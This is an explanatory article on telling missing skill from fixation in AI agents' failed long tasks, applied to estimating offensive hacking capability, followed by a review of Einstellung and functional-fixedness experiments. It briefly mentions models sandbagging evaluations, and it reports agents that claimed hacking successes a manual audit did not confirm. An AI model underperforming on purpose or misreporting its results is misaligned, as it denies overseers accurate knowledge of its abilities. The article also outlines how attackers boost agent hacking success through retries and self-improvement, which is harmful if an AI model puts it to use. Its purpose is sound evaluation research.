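# Missing skill or fixation: why AI agents fail at long tasks, and what failed attacks say about offensive capability

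## What are the two kinds of failure, and why does the difference matter?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works towards a goal by taking actions with tools, reading the results and acting again. For example, an agent fixing a piece of software opens the files, changes a line, runs the software, reads the error message and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps, without a person choosing each step. The model only produces text. The scaffold (called a harness in some papers) is the software, prompts, tools and memory around the model that turn its text into actions. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and shortens the history when it grows too long for the model to read. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to stop, and a transcript is the record of a run.

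An agent that fails at a long task may lack a skill the task needs, or it may have the skills but keep pursuing an approach that does not work. Psychologists have studied the second kind of failure in people since the 1930s, under the names Einstellung and functional fixedness. The two kinds support different conclusions about what the model could do with a better setup or a second attempt, and the difference is serious when the task is breaking into a computer system.

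### How evaluators measure agents

The trouble arises mostly in long-horizon tasks, which have many steps that depend on earlier ones. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warns that an agent's mistakes can spread and compound over many turns. Some of these tasks are also long for humans. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to work through The Last Ones, a practice network on which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models.

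A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by giving an agent tasks and checking the results, usually automatically for programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set, gives agents real bug reports from Python projects and then runs each project's tests. The agent passes if the failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks. Because a model's output varies between runs, evaluators repeat each task and report either the share of runs that passed or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. As Anthropic points out, the score measures the model and the scaffold together.

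A pass rate doesn't show why agents failed. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* illustrates this with 6,390 runs at hacking exercises. Several of the agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said, in some form, that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. When an agent stops early with such a message, the run gives very little evidence about whether the model could have solved the task.

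### One failed repair, four explanations

Suppose a library has a small program that calculates due dates for fourteen-day loans. Three of the program's forty tests fail, all for books borrowed in late October, because the due date comes out one day early. The program counts fourteen days as 336 hours, starting from midnight on the day of the loan. The day the clocks go back has 25 hours, so the count ends at eleven in the evening on the day before the book is due. Counting calendar days instead of hours would fix the bug. An evaluator gives an agent the code and a limit of 200 actions. The agent uses them all, the three tests still fail, and the evaluator records a failure.

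One explanation is a **missing skill**, which means the model cannot devise or carry out a step the task requires, even with the necessary tools, enough time and a fresh start. In this example, the model either never connects the October dates with the clock change, or does so but cannot write date arithmetic that accounts for the change. It fails the same way in twenty fresh runs and in a run with ten times the budget.

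The cause may instead be **missing resources**, where the scaffold did not supply a tool, document, memory or budget that the model could have used. Suppose the scaffold saves space by showing the model only the first twenty lines of the test output, but the dates of the failing loans are on line thirty. The same model repairs the program in a few minutes when it sees the whole output. This is easy to mistake for a missing skill when looking only at scores, because a hundred more runs with the old scaffold would probably fail too. Budget can also be the missing resource. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

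**Fixation** means that the agent can carry out the steps of a working approach but keeps pursuing one that is failing. The library agent notices a rounding function early on and reasonably suspects it, since errors of exactly one day often come from rounding. It changes the rounding, runs the tests, gets the same three failures, and is still trying different changes to the rounding at action 200. Yet when the same model is asked directly, in a new conversation, how to add fourteen calendar days across a clock change, it writes the correct line at once. Three of ten fresh runs also happen to start with the dates, and those finish within twenty actions.

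The opposite fault is **under-commitment**, in which the agent keeps surveying the problem and breaking it into smaller parts but never acts on what it has found. It reads every file and lists nine possible causes, with the clock change fourth. It then splits each cause into sub-questions, writes a plan, and begins a second survey to check the first, without ever editing the line that needs to change.

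In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for security flaws in business software, the model GLM 5.2 spent more than 275 turns of one run on variations of one kind of request without revising the assumption behind them, which looks like fixation. In another run, the model Kimi K2.6 found a missing permission check in the source code but never tried the test that would have confirmed it, which looks like under-commitment. Neither transcript is enough to establish this, because the definition of fixation includes a claim about what the agent could have done, and that claim needs evidence from outside the failed run.

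A study of AI research by agents shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of failure apart. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and made no fundamental change of approach after that, although both finished with more than half of their main budget unspent. A shortage of money therefore does not explain the result. Fixation might, but the agents also misjudged what counts as publishable research, which could be a gap in skill. The same doubt applies to agents that search for information. *SearchAuditor* (2026) traced only 22.8% of failures to evidence that the agent never retrieved, and found that 47.1% of the text the agents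 generated came after the decisive error and never repaired it. Those agents mostly had the evidence, but they may have lacked the skill to use it properly.

A run can also fail for several connected reasons. The library agent may keep working on rounding because the test output is cut off and nothing it can see points to another problem. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 291 failed hacking runs and assigned a run several causes where the transcript supported it.

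### From failed runs to a ceiling

When an agent fails every run, a reader might infer that the model cannot do the task, and therefore that nobody can do it with the model's help. The first conclusion holds if the model lacks a necessary skill, but not if a restart, a hint or a better scaffold would have led to success. In that case, the second conclusion is unsupported too.

Before deciding whether an agent failed because of a missing skill or fixation, evaluators must rule out broken test environments, safety refusals and deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging"). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes all three among the threats to a valid score that it collects from transcripts.

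More runs help rule out bad luck. An agent that succeeds in one independent run out of ten will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. More runs don't help with a fault that every run shares, such as the library scaffold's twenty-line limit. Anthropic advises that when one of the strongest current models fails a task in all of a hundred runs, the most likely cause is a broken task.

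Philosophers draw a related distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (showing it). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports an account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This account handles sandbagging well, since a sandbagging model is not trying, but it is harder to apply to fixation. The library agent tries very hard at the wrong thing, so whether it "would succeed if it tried" depends on whether trying includes changing course. One can object that changing course is itself a skill, in which case some fixation is missing skill.

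An evaluator can safely report only that a model failed under the conditions tested, not that it cannot do the task. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that does not say how testers elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual test, with a modest budget and one chance to submit, to examining a human expert "under severe time pressure". If scores are still rising with budget when the evaluation stops, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound.

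Successes are better evidence than failures, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. But reported successes are not always genuine. The systems that Yu and colleagues tested reported 132 successes in 360 runs, and a manual audit confirmed 69.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts and tools, more budget, or further training. Evaluators can always do more of it, so they have to decide which failures to repair before reporting a score. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends in its guidelines that evaluators fix "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, or count those runs as successes. "Real" failures, which have no obvious fix, stay in the score if a good-faith effort on practice tasks does not remove them. "Tradeoffs"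 fall between the two, because a repair that helps on one task may harm performance on others.

METR's guidelines count some forms of fixation as spurious failures and others as tradeoffs. They list "fixations" and repetitive behaviour among the spurious failures, but they put pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long among the tradeoffs, next to giving up on an approach too easily. The latter two are tradeoffs because reducing one can increase the other. A scaffold that makes the library agent abandon any idea after three failed attempts will stop it from fixating on the rounding function, but on some other task the same rule will make it abandon a correct idea that needed a fourth attempt. The label matters because an evaluator must repair a spurious failure but may, after some effort on practice tasks, treat a remaining tradeoff failure as a limit of the model. METR called its recommendations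 informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories work as it expected.

### Why offensive capability is the hard case

Offensive capability is a model's ability to help someone break into computer systems. Evaluators measure it mostly with two kinds of exercise. In penetration testing, a tester simulates an attack on a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or system to obtain hidden text, called the flag, which proves success.

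Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, read 200 transcripts of failed attempts and attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge. In the other 58%, the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run but then planned badly or lost track of its findings. Committing too early to one line of attack accounted for 16% of all failures, and continuing to gather information without acting on it accounted for 12%. This classification is slightly generous to the agents, because using a tool properly early in a run does not prove that the agent could have devised the step it missed later.

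For an ordinary customer, the cause of a failure often matters little. The library wants its program fixed, and if the agent spends the afternoon on a rounding function, the program is still broken. The customer also needs the agent to succeed nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. An agent that succeeds in three out of four runs has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, but about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs.

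An attacker can also change the setup. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways to do this without outside help: run the agent again, allow it more turns, revise the prompt after each failure, train the model on its own successes, and have it redesign its own scaffold. Hacking favours this kind of effort because it is usually clear whether the attacker got in, and a successful attack can make money. With less than $36 of computing, Wei and colleagues raised an agent's success rate on a set of CTF tasks by more than 40% over its starting level. How easily they did this is more worrying than the size of the gain, which may not carry over to current models because the tasks came from a competition for high-school students and the model was small by today's standards.

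The same experiments show why the kind of failure matters to an attacker. Extra turns within a run often achieved little because the agent kept repeating the same command. A new run starts without that history, so an attacker can recover from some cases of fixation by restarting the agent, without understanding what went wrong, but no number of restarts will supply a skill the model lacks.

Safety policy depends on evaluators telling the two kinds of failure apart, because AI companies promise stronger safeguards once a model passes some threshold of dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these promises partly on whether the company justifies why its elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. One company received 50% on that criterion because it named suitable methods, such as further training and tool use, but did not connect them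 to any account of what attackers would do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

However, attackers can retry freely only where the target can be reset or exists in many copies, such as a program they have downloaded. Wei and colleagues allow the attacker only one attempt at targets such as a live login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords. Hints are also harder to get outside the laboratory. An evaluator who knows the solution can point a stuck agent towards it and learn that the model had the skill all along, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar system usually does not know what hint to give.

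## What did the experiments on Einstellung and functional fixedness find?

The library agent had a plausible first idea and never moved on from it. Psychologists have produced the same behaviour in people by giving them a habit or a cue, then a problem where that habit or cue misleads them. In the **Einstellung effect**, a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one, or one that works when the familiar method fails. (Einstellung is German for "attitude" or "set", and psychologists writing in English often call the effect a mental set.) In **functional fixedness**, an object's usual use keeps people from seeing another use for it.

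These experiments include a comparison group that gets the same problem without the habit or the cue. If nearly everyone in that group solves it, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why many people in the other group fail.

### Luchins's water jars

In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. The jars have no markings, so a solver can only fill a jar to the brim, empty it, or pour from one jar into another. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B, or B − A − 2C.

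Luchins gave people five training problems that this formula solves. He then gave them two "critical" problems, which can be solved with either the formula or a shorter method. Only the shorter method works on the next problem, called the "extinction" problem.

| Problem | Jars A, B, C | Target | Trained method, B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | none |
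| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 = 20 | A − C: 23 − 3 = 20 |
| Critical | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | A + C: 15 + 3 = 18 |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, which is wrong | A − C: 28 − 3 = 25 |

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of experts* that more than 80% of the trained people missed the short method on the critical problems and kept using the long one. On the extinction problem, 64% of them failed to find a solution, compared with 5% of a group that skipped the training and began with the critical problems.

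The 64% who failed the extinction problem matter more than the 80% who used the long formula on the critical problems, because the long formula still gives the right answer there and people who use it have little reason to look for another method. Those who failed the extinction problem missed a single subtraction. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reports that some of them gave up and said the problem was impossible. So when a solver says a task can't be done, that is weak evidence that the solver lacks the ability to do it.

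Luchins also tried warning trained people, "Don't be blind". More than half of them then found the A + C solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), though a large minority still missed it. The warning contained no arithmetic and did not mention a shorter method. Other remedies helped less. In a 1950 passage reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Abraham and Edith Luchins wrote that attempts to prevent or weaken the habit had mostly been ineffective. Their own new attempts, which included using real jars and water instead of numbers on paper, also had little success.

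Luchins believed that one training problem was enough to create the habit and that more made no difference, but he never tested this systematically. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested it in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They gave 81 American students 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 training problems, after excluding students who already knew the puzzle. With no training, 76% used the short method on both of the first two critical problems. After one training problem the figure was 22%, and after forty it was 7%. Most of the drop came after one problem, as Luchins had thought, but further practice made people less flexible overall. Practice also made them faster as long as the problems stayed the same. Students who had one training problem spent 32 seconds on it, while those who had forty spent 18 seconds on the last.

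### Duncker's boxes

Luchins built up a habit in his subjects through repeated success. The German psychologist Karl Duncker showed that people can get stuck without any practice, just because of how the materials are laid out. In *On Problem-Solving* (1945, a translation of his 1935 German book), he asked people to fix three small candles to a door at eye level. They had various objects on a table, including tacks and three small cardboard boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand a candle on each.

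Duncker varied only what the boxes held. One group got empty boxes, and the other got boxes containing candles, tacks and matches, so that people first saw each box as a container. All seven people with empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven with full boxes did. Duncker found differences in the same direction with other objects, such as pliers that people had to use as a support after first using them as pliers.

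Results from groups of seven are weak evidence on their own. Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 people in *Functional Fixedness as Related to Problem Solving* (1952) and confirmed the effect. Of the 28 people given empty boxes, 24 (86%) solved the problem, compared with 12 of the 29 (41%) given full boxes.

Both groups had every object they needed, and nobody had to learn a new technique, since anyone can push a tack through cardboard. Some people solved the problem even with full boxes, and about one in seven failed with empty ones. At that rate, roughly four of the seventeen people who failed with full boxes would have failed with empty ones too, for reasons other than functional fixedness. The results show how much the arrangement lowered the group's success rate, but not which four people these were.

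### Chess masters and the smothered mate

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether these effects occur only in beginners facing unfamiliar puzzles or also in experts. They studied chess players, whose skill is unusually easy to measure because ratings are based on results against other rated players.

Their main position contained two ways to force checkmate. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know, in which the attacker sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The experimenters asked players to find the shortest win and think aloud, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a second position, with one bishop moved to rule out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. The experimenters used this "extinction problem" to check whether the players could find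 the short mate at all. A separate set of weaker players saw only the second position.

| Players (number) | Skill, in standard deviations above average | Found the short mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | — |
| International Masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
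| Class A (8) | 2 | — | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | — | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | — | 0% |

All the experts who missed the short mate on the first board found it on the second, so they had the skill. To measure how much the familiar idea had hurt their performance, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did about as well without the distraction. International Masters facing both solutions performed about as well as Class A players facing only the short one, Masters about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters about as well as Class C players. Each gap is three standard deviations of skill (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around the average). A player three standard deviations weaker than an opponent has almost no chance of winning a game.

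The estimate from this one position is less reliable than it sounds. The Masters' 18% is two players out of eleven, and the Class B players' 13% is one out of eight. Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, which fits a drop of three standard deviations but also a larger one. A second experiment gives better support, with 36 new experts and four other problems in which a familiar move won an advantage but a less familiar one won more. The strongest group, made up of Grandmasters and International Masters, found the best move 92% of the time, the Masters 69% and the Candidate Masters 35%. The three groups of weaker players, tested with the familiar move unavailable, scored 91%, 66% and 47%. The drop was again about three standard deviations, and every expert who had missed a best move found it once the familiar one was removed, as in the first experiment.

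All the experts, including the Candidate Masters, found the best move in a fifth, easier problem despite the familiar alternative, but more than half of the Class C players missed it. A familiar idea therefore blocks a better one more strongly when the better one is harder for the solver to find.

Strong players who knew the answers badly underestimated the effect. Twelve of them, who had seen both solutions to the smothered-mate position, predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short mate. One remarked that no Master would miss it. In fact, only 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters found it. Anyone who reads the transcript of a failed run with the solution at hand could make the same mistake, because a step that looks obvious afterwards may not have been obvious to a capable solver.

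### Where the players looked

All the players in the smothered-mate experiment noticed the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed to find one searched for about as long as those who succeeded, roughly seven to ten seconds, so they had not given up sooner.

The same three psychologists, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, answered this in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) by recording players' eye movements. Players who said they were looking for a better solution kept looking at the squares involved in the one they already had, and spent little time on the squares they needed for the three-move mate. Players who saw only the version without the smothered mate divided their attention evenly at first, then turned to the important squares shortly before announcing the answer.

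Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, explain this as a self-reinforcing cycle. A familiar feature of the problem brings a known pattern to mind. The pattern directs attention to information relevant to it, so the solver mostly takes in what fits. That information seems to confirm the pattern, which makes the solver even less likely to attend to alternatives. The solver doesn't notice this happening and believes the search is open-minded. When Bilalić and McLeod told players that the quick mate had been on the earlier board too, one player insisted that it must have been a different problem.

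The eye-tracking evidence is limited because only five players, all of about the same strength, worked on the two-solution board. Eye tracking also can't show whether looking at particular squares caused the failure. A player who can think of only one idea will naturally look at the squares it involves, so the narrow gaze could be a result of the fixation rather than its cause. The mismatch between what the players reported and what they did is better supported. It matters for reading transcripts because an agent may write that it is considering other approaches while every action it takes belongs to the old one.

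In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found an equally large Einstellung effect in people who thought aloud while solving water-jar problems and people who solved them silently, which suggests that thinking aloud did not alter the effect.

### When the familiar method stops working

On the two-solution boards, the familiar idea also won the game, only more slowly, and nothing on the board indicated that the players needed to look further. An agent that fails a task, by contrast, is using an approach that does not work, and the evidence that people stay fixated in that situation is weaker.

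Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested the difference directly with 17 expert and 17 novice players. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. The eight experts who chose it kept looking at the part of the board it involved, while the nine who found the best move gradually looked away. In three other problems the familiar-looking move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked away from that part of the board. The result for the good move comes from a single problem, but it agrees with the earlier chess experiments, in which every expert recovered once the smothered mate became impossible.

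In another comparison, experts who had first struggled with the two-solution board did find the short mate on the second board, but they took 78 seconds, while equally strong players who started with the second board took 37. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the old idea kept distracting players after it had stopped working. A delay like this could by itself make an agent with a limited number of actions fail a task.

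Luchins's 64% is the strongest evidence on the other side, but it has not replicated consistently. In the experiment by Crooks and McNeil, 83% of all the students solved the extinction problem, including every student who had five training problems, the number Luchins used. Failures became common only after much more practice, with 25% of the students failing after twenty training problems and 57% after forty. The groups averaged fewer than fourteen people, so these percentages are rough. The extinction problem also seems to have weakened the habit for some students. Of the 81 students, 24 used the short method on both critical problems before it, and 44 used it on both critical problems after it.

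People sometimes keep trying a method that has never worked for them. They did this on the difficult puzzles that Duncker studied, which require the solver to see the problem in a new way.

Fixation can also lead people to wrongly rule something out. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues showed three similar positions to twelve chess players who specialised in one line of play. A standard plan was right in the first position. In the second it was wrong because a bishop stood on a different square, and all twelve players correctly rejected it. In the third the bishop was still on that square, but another change made the plan right again. Only four players, all Grandmasters, found it. Most of the others mentioned the plan but dismissed it without properly checking whether their reason for rejecting it in the second position still held.

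### Does expertise make fixation worse?

If a familiar idea can block a better one, people who know more might do worse, since they have more familiar ideas. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, argued that knowledge of a subject can confine a solver's search to ideas that don't include the solution. Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, gives figures from the same doctoral research.

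In each word puzzle, the solver saw three words and had to find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. Some puzzles began with a word that suggests baseball. For "plate, broken, rest", the baseball answer "home" is correct, because it gives home plate, broken home and rest home. For "plate, broken, shot", "home" fits the first two words but not the third, and the answer is "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so a baseball fan had several seconds to settle on "home" before the third word ruled it out.

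Twenty-four students were split into two halves by their score on a baseball quiz. Both halves solved 50% of the puzzles unrelated to baseball. On the misleading puzzles, the students who knew less about baseball solved 40% and those who knew more solved 15%. The more knowledgeable students also gave more wrong answers related to baseball, on 31% of the misleading puzzles compared with 11% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance because the sample was so small.

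The title of the 1998 paper refers to expertise, which overstates what the students in the 1997 experiment knew. Wiley counted anyone who scored at least 15 out of 45 on the quiz as having high knowledge, and the best score was 32. Bilalić and colleagues object that even a real baseball expert is not an expert at word puzzles, so the experiment shows that irrelevant knowledge can intrude, not that experts are inflexible in their own field. They make the same objection to other studies that Wiley cites. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, but they still played the changed game better. In another study, waitresses and bartenders judged the angle of the water in a tilted glass less accurately than other people, but a more controlled replication in 1997 found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

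In the chess experiments, however, which tested experts inside their own field, the strongest players resisted the familiar idea best, and on some problems they saw the better move first. Their greater knowledge probably helped, because an idea that was unusual for a Candidate Master was less unusual for a Grandmaster, so it is hard to separate flexibility from skill. A Candidate Master who misses the short mate on the first board is fixated, since he finds it on the second, but a little more chess knowledge might have helped him find it on the first.

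Wiley's second experiment tested whether a break helps. Forty volunteers attempted the puzzles twice, either back to back or with ten minutes of other demanding tasks in between. Half had first done a task, presented as a memory test, that planted the wrong answers. People with little baseball knowledge improved more on the second attempt if they had a break, while those with more knowledge improved less. Wiley suggests that a wrong idea planted by recent events fades during a break, whereas one from long-standing knowledge returns as soon as the person sees the problem again.

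Each combination of conditions had only about five people, so this result is tentative. If it holds for AI agents, restarting a run should help when the agent became stuck on something that happened during the run, but much less when training leads the model to the same wrong approach every time.

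## How did psychologists tell a blocked solver from one who lacked the skill?

To show that a person is blocked rather than unable, a psychologist has to get that person, or someone similar, to solve the problem without teaching them how. Psychologists have tried comparison groups, altered problems, hints and breaks. The nine-dot problem, a drawing puzzle from 1930, is the best example of how these methods can mislead. For decades, the usual explanation of its difficulty was a fixation that accounts for only part of it.

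### Comparison groups and altered problems

A comparison group, such as Luchins's untrained solvers, works well when the experimenter creates the block but badly when the block comes from everyday life, because then the comparison group has it too.

An experimenter can also change a problem so that the habitual method no longer works, as Bilalić and colleagues did by moving one bishop. But on many puzzles the habitual method never works, and people keep using it anyway.

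For those puzzles the experimenter can instead change the problem so that solvers no longer have to overcome the habit. *Insight and search in Katona's Five-Square problem*, by Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, reports an experiment in which people saw sixteen sticks laid out as five squares and had to make four squares by moving three sticks. The solution breaks the figure into two separate groups of sticks, which people are slow to consider. Eighteen of 42 people found it within fifteen minutes. Another 42 people started from the four squares and had to make the five, which takes the same moves in reverse. All of them succeeded, almost immediately. So the people who failed the original problem probably did not lack skill in moving sticks or recognising squares. The comparison isn't perfect, since the five squares form a symmetrical figure that may be easier to aim for.

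### The nine-dot problem

The psychologist Norman Maier described the nine-dot problem in 1930. The dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver has to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Kershaw and Ohlsson report in *Training for Insight* that fewer than 5% of university students solve it in a few minutes.

The dots are numbered here from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. The solution's first line starts at dot 1, runs along the top row and continues past dot 3 onto blank paper. The second turns back diagonally through dots 6 and 8 and ends on blank paper below dot 7. The third goes straight up through 7 and 4 to 1, and the last runs diagonally from 1 through 5 to 9.

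Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive whole shapes, believed people failed because they saw the dots as a closed square and never thought of drawing outside it, although the rules allow this. If that is right, rearranging the dots so that they no longer form a square should help, and so should practice in extending lines beyond a figure. Experimenters found that both helped. Telling people that they may draw outside the square should also help, and if the square is the only obstacle, nearly everyone should then succeed.

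### Telling people to draw outside the square

In 1981, the American psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested this with the nine-dot problem, in which people try to connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. They told people that the lines could leave the square, but most still failed. The instruction worked only in combination with hints that gave away part of the solution. *Key Actions in Insight Problems* (Kershaw, 2004) reports that 62% solved the problem when Weisberg and Alba also drew the first line. The other 38% failed even though they knew they could leave the square and had only three lines left to find. Weisberg and Alba concluded that people lacked relevant experience, which is closer to a missing skill than to fixation.

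One reply is that instructions may not undo a habit of perception, just as knowing about a visual illusion doesn't make it disappear. Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne report some evidence for this in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*. They trained thirty students for the nine-dot problem and told them they would have to draw outside the dots, but twelve stayed inside anyway. On a version with the top row shifted sideways, which breaks up the square, only two of thirty stayed inside.

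But the reply doesn't explain why some people left the square and still failed. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, point out that Weisberg and Alba's subjects drew lines outside the square but often could not solve the problem. They also describe an earlier experiment with forty people who said they had solved the puzzle before. Sixteen failed to solve it again in two thirty-second attempts, and thirteen of those sixteen drew lines outside the dots. Those thirteen seem to have remembered the trick without being able to use it to solve the puzzle.

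Visual hints helped little more than verbal ones. In *When insight just won't come*, Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) tried cues such as two empty circles outside the square, next to the corner dots. These cues raised the solution rate only slightly.

### Why the wrong approach looks promising

MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed a different explanation in 2001. People choose whichever line passes through the most dots, and judge it by how many dots and lines remain. They look one to four lines ahead. They sometimes consider going outside the figure, but only when they can see that every line inside it will leave too many dots for the remaining lines.

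This realisation comes so late because a solver who looks only one line ahead has no reason to doubt the approach until one line is left. Covering nine dots with four lines requires an average of 2.25 dots per line. A line along the top row covers three, leaving six dots for three lines, or two per line. A line down the right side covers two more, and a line along the bottom another two, so the solver is still on schedule. Dots 4 and 5 remain, and no straight line from the bottom left corner passes through both.

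Ormerod and colleagues tested a consequence of this theory on 136 adults. About half had to cover the nine dots with three lines instead of four, which is possible with long, slightly slanted lines because the dots have some width. Solvers fall behind sooner in this version, because after a first line through three dots, each remaining line must cover three more, and no line continuing from the first can do that inside the square. More people solved the three-line version (35%) than the four-line version (12%). People seem to look for a new idea once they can see that the old one is failing. Ormerod and colleagues concede that the square could also explain the result, since four lines may suggest the four sides of a square and three lines do not.

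MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle also drew the first line for people. More people solved the problem when that line stayed inside the square than when it ran beyond it. This is hard to explain if the square is the main obstacle, because a line that crosses its edge shows people that they may leave it.

This theory makes the boundary between fixation and missing skill less clear. People stay on a failing approach because they habitually prefer the line that covers the most dots, and those who are able to plan fewer lines ahead will notice the failure later.

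### Several difficulties at once

The psychologists Trina Kershaw and Stellan Ohlsson thought earlier researchers had described the habit wrongly. They believed that people avoid turning where there is no dot, but don't much mind extending a line beyond the dots. Someone who hears that lines may leave the square can therefore extend one and still miss the solution, which requires a turn on blank paper. In two variants that MacGregor and his co-authors had tested, 88% of people succeeded within four attempts when every turn fell on a dot, compared with 27% when one turn fell on blank paper.

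Kershaw and Ohlsson then gave students twelve practice puzzles. Of those who practised crossing lines and changing direction on blank paper, 63% solved a variant of the nine-dot problem, compared with 37% of untrained students. Another group practised only the opposite habits, and 27% of them solved it, which is not reliably lower than the untrained rate. These habits may already have been too strong for a short exercise to strengthen. If so, the untrained students were also blocked, and comparing them with the 27% group would understate the block's effect.

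The same kind of practice helped much less with the original nine-dot problem. The table compares it with other forms of help. Time limits and the number of attempts varied between experiments, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| Help with the nine-dot problem | Solved it | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in turning on blank paper | 15% (12 of 80) | Kershaw and colleagues |
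| Practice in drawing or recognising the shape of the solution | 12% (7 of 60) | Kershaw and colleagues |
| Turning practice and shape recognition, with explanations and feedback | 40% (12 of 30) | Kershaw and colleagues |
| First line drawn for the solver | 6% after ten attempts, 47% after ten more | MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle |
| First line drawn, plus the instruction to go outside the square | 62% | Weisberg and Alba |

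Students who practised unhelpful turns or an irrelevant shape almost never solved the problem (1 of 80 and 1 of 60), so each kind of relevant practice did help a little on its own. Kershaw and colleagues conclude that several difficulties act together. The dots look like a square, people have learned from childhood connect-the-dots puzzles to turn on dots, the shape of the solution is unfamiliar, and people can plan only a few lines in their heads. Removing one difficulty leaves the others in place. The dispute lasted so long because supporters of a single cause could point to a rise in the solution rate, while critics could point to all the people who still failed.

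Removing one difficulty can also make another worse. Öllinger and colleagues note that people who stay inside the square have few lines to choose from, but once they accept that a line can end anywhere on the paper, the choice is almost unlimited. They found a similar pattern with the sticks. Marking only a stick to move, or only a place to put one, had little effect. Without hints, 18 of 42 people solved the problem. With both hints, 28 of 41 solved it when the stick was marked first, and 31 of 42 when the place was marked first.

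The case for multiple difficulties is convincing, but we cannot tell from these experiments how many people had the necessary skill to begin with. The students in the 40% group had learned to recognise the shape of the solution, and the experimenters had told them that they needed it. Some of the twelve who succeeded may have learned how to solve the problem from the training. The eighteen who failed had received so much help that fixation on the square probably does not fully explain their failure, though twelve students never went outside it.

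### Problems where a small hint was enough

On some other problems, people needed very little help. In an experiment Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution is to tie a heavy object, such as a pair of pliers, to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. People overlook this partly because they think of pliers as a tool for gripping.

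Maier set one of the cords swinging as a hint, which helped people find the solution. In later interviews, only about a third of them realised they had received a hint, according to *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso*. The others gave different, sometimes inventive, explanations of how they had thought of the solution. A solver's own account is therefore poor evidence of how much a hint contributed.

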